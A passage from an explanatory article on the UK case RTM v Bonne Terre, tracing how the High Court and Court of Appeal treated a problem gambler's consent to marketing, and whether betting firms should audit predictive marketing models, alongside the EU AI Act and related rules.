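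SBG's witnesses accepted that some of the customers most attractive to the marketing team might also be those most at risk. This doesn't show that the models had learned to recognise addiction, because they could have rated RTM highly for betting often and responding to emails, without distinguishing him from an enthusiast who could afford his betting.

### The High Court looks at the gambler

British law requires consent for most cookies and, with some exceptions, for marketing emails. Consent must be a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and the company has to prove that the person consented.

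RTM clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner in April 2017. SBG's records showed that he opted in to marketing on 26 July, which he didn't remember doing, and the company began sending it to him two days later. In 2018, SBG revised its terms to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its records showed that he ticked four boxes to say he had read and accepted the new documents. He said he hadn't read the privacy policy and would have ticked the boxes only to make them go away.

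Collins Rice asked three questions about consent. The first was whether RTM had actually understood and wanted what he was agreeing to. If not, the second was whether he had freely chosen to agree without understanding it, as people do when they can't be bothered to read the small print. The third was whether SBG had enough evidence of either. She decided that his gambling problem had impaired his choices too much for his consent to count, though she said it might be "a fine balance".

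Collins Rice thought SBG's 2018 process was good enough that a customer who ticked the boxes had probably made a real choice. But the evidence about RTM himself outweighed that general probability. A company could therefore follow a good process and still break the law because of an addiction it knew nothing about. She accepted this as a risk of marketing gambling to people online.

### The Court of Appeal looks at the box

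In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), Lord Justice Warby held in the Court of Appeal, with two other judges agreeing, that consent depends on what a person communicates, typically by ticking a box. The four conditions are also objective. A court deciding whether consent was informed, for example, looks at what the company told the customer, not at what he took in. It is irrelevant whether he was vulnerable or his ability to choose was impaired.

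Warby relied partly on the legal definition, which describes consent as an "indication" that "signifies agreement". This was consistent with *Planet49*, a case about an online lottery, in which the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked was not consent, because the user hadn't done anything to agree.

Warby also thought Collins Rice's test was unworkable. No company could design a system that guaranteed free choice in her sense, since a customer might be ticking the box because a third party was holding a gun to his head. Sellers of alcohol and other businesses would face the same problem. The law generally holds adults with mental capacity to their decisions, even unwise ones, and he could find no clear scale for measuring the "quality" of RTM's consent or point at which it became too low. SBG had also lacked a fair chance to respond to the test, because Collins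 Rice had devised it herself.

SBG and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had proposed a compromise in which consent might be invalid if a company knew, or ought to have known, that a customer was addicted. RTM's lawyers did not adopt the argument, and Warby rejected it. He held that a company's knowledge has no bearing on whether a customer has consented. Under the proposal, a court would have to investigate both the customer's condition and the company's knowledge, and the company might have to prove that it neither knew nor should have known about the addiction.

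Warby's test is easier for companies to follow, but under it consent offers little protection against a model that targets people in a vulnerable state. Ticking a consent box has the same legal effect during a manic episode as in a stable week. Warby suggested an exception for a customer who tells the company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, because his agreement might then no longer be unambiguous. This would rarely help people in a manic episode, because they often don't recognise that they are in one.

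### What is left to decide

The Court of Appeal said that the case must return to the High Court but did not decide which issues should go back. SBG accepts that the way it got consent for cookies before the 2018 revision was inadequate. The courts still have to decide whether RTM's apparent opt-in of July 2017 met the four conditions, judged objectively. His claims that SBG processed his data unfairly and broke other data protection principles also remain.

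Warby suggested in passing that using a person's data might be unfair if the company "knew or should have known" that a condition had overborne their will or compromised their ability to choose. A court could consider whether the company had also breached a Gambling Commission code meant to protect vulnerable people. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says that these remarks may have made a different line of argument possible.

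But RTM hasn't argued his case this way. His existing complaints of unfairness concern SBG's privacy notices. He says they named consent as the legal basis for marketing and didn't make the company's various purposes clear. A trial of those complaints could end without a ruling on what SBG should have known about his addiction.

A company's knowledge could also matter under the rule that sometimes lets it use personal data without consent if it needs them for its "legitimate interests". SBG's barrister accepted that a gambling company couldn't rely on this rule to market to a problem gambler if it had "grounds to know" about the problem. Collins Rice had made no finding that SBG had such grounds.

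On 28 September 2026, the Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on some of his points. The court's case page, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists three issues but doesn't specify which it will hear: whether consent has a subjective element, when the Court of Appeal may decide an issue without hearing from one side, and when it may send a case back to a different judge. If the Supreme Court restores a subjective test, a customer's state of mind could again invalidate consent, whatever the company knew.

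### Applying the phrase to an unexamined model

Suppose a betting company uses a score like the one DraftKings allegedly used and has never checked what drives it. The score is highest for people chasing losses. The dispute would be about whether the company should have known that these customers were addicted, since few people would say it knew just because it gave them high scores.

Warby's phrase concerns a particular person at a particular time. A company with a result like the one in the invented audit of DraftKings would know that its score picks out people at risk, but 96% of the high scorers would not exclude themselves. A court could still find for the company if it required knowledge about one customer, or it could decide that using the score was unfair once the company should have known whom the score selected. Warby didn't address this choice, which may determine whether the rule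 has much effect on predictive models.

The risk was foreseeable when SBG was marketing to RTM. *Combatting problem gambling with data analytics* (2015), a post on the British government's Open Policy Making blog, describes a study that linked players' loyalty-card records to survey answers from 4,001 people. The researchers identified 19 possible markers of harm and concluded that customer data could be used to identify who was at risk. That study concerned gambling machines, though, and automated detection was not yet standard online. According to PwC's *Remote Gambling Research* (2017), operators still relied mainly on manual reviews, such as a conversation with a trained call-centre worker.

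SBG also had the technical skill to investigate. According to DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers*, it was using machine learning to find customers who needed help. DataIQ's *Data-driven brand marketer* describes a promotion at Sky Vegas, SBG's online casino, that used real-time data to give bonuses to "unlucky" players. Over two months, players who received the bonus were less likely than a control group to have stopped playing one, seven or 14 days later. The promotion wasn't part of RTM's case, and staying active isn't evidence of addiction. But a company that can measure whether a bonus keeps people playing can usually also check how many of them later exclude themselves.

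Courts don't readily assume that a betting company should have noticed a gambling problem. In *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)*, a property owner who had lost over £1.4 million in ten years argued that Betfair knew or ought to have known about his problem, but the Court of Appeal ruled against him. Gough Square Chambers' *Gough Trading Law Issue 127* (2026) reports that the court found no breach of the Gambling Commission's code and said that a breach would not have made the bets void. Gibson sued for negligence and unjust enrichment, so the ruling doesn't settle what counts as unfair use of data.

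### Does a duty to know require a company to look?

A "should have known" test would protect very few people if a company could avoid it by never examining its model. Data protection law already supports, to some extent, a duty to examine it. The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that their processing is fair, and to assess the risks in advance when profiling is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A betting company could hardly do that assessment properly without asking whether its marketing reaches addicts.

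The main objection is that the company would have to infer which customers are ill, and might then misuse or leak a list of suspected addicts. The law gives health data extra protection, and RTM argues that SBG's records qualified because they revealed a gambling problem. A company that labelled customers like him to protect them could face the same complaint.

The labels would also often be wrong. According to DataIQ, about 0.5% of gamblers in England have a gambling problem. Suppose an operator has a million customers, 5,000 of whom have a problem, and its test correctly classifies 90% of people with a problem and 90% of those without. The test flags 4,500 people with a problem and 99,500 without one, so about 96% of the flags are wrong. Problem gambling may be more common among online customers, in which case a smaller share of the flags would be wrong. Researchers at the University of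 Sydney found that models can help identify at-risk customers early, without a long account history. But the researchers advise operators to use the results to offer proportionate support and not to label anyone definitively, because false positives remain likely.

The objection is strong against a duty to diagnose each customer, but much weaker against a duty to audit the model. A betting company can compare old marketing scores with later self-exclusions without guessing at anyone's health. If the audit finds a problem, the company can withhold bonuses when deposits rise sharply, as DraftKings could have done. Collins Rice pointed out that online gambling companies can let customers gamble without marketing to them. A court might reasonably expect a betting company to run this audit without expecting every travel agent to check customers' medical records for mania.

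### The European Union's rules

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act deals with exploitation more directly. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

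A company can break this rule without intending to exploit anyone, because an effect is enough. The article also covers the vulnerabilities of a "specific group of persons", so evidence that a score disproportionately picks out vulnerable customers could matter even if the company knew nothing about them individually. The foreseeability test in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines would still matter.

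The list of vulnerabilities is narrower than Strümke and colleagues' definition, which might cover a single anxious evening. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so bipolar disorder could qualify even though each episode passes. Gambling addiction is harder to classify, although heavy debts might count as an economic situation. The Commission's guidelines exclude the kind of loneliness anyone may experience, but say that the separate ban on manipulative techniques may cover exploiting it.

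The harm must also be significant. Under the guidelines, this depends on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm is and whether it accumulates, so a long series of small losses could qualify. Debts from a manic spending spree might also qualify, though an unwanted ticket to Las Vegas probably wouldn't. It is still uncertain how regulators will apply these tests to a marketing score. The AI Act wouldn't help RTM, because he gambled in Britain years before it existed.

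The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms such as Facebook from targeting advertisements by using sensitive data, including health data, to profile people. Platforms also may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. These limits don't cover a betting company's own emails. The EU's Court of Justice has held that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a protected fact only indirectly, but it is unclear whether this extends to a correlation that a model has learned but nobody has noticed.

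The Digital Services Act explicitly exempts platforms from having to process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor. Lawmakers could write a similar exemption into a duty to protect people with an addiction, while still requiring companies to audit their models with data they already hold.

The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act to strengthen consumer law. Its 2025 consultation on the Act covered addictive design and personalised marketing that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, so new duties for companies are probably years away.
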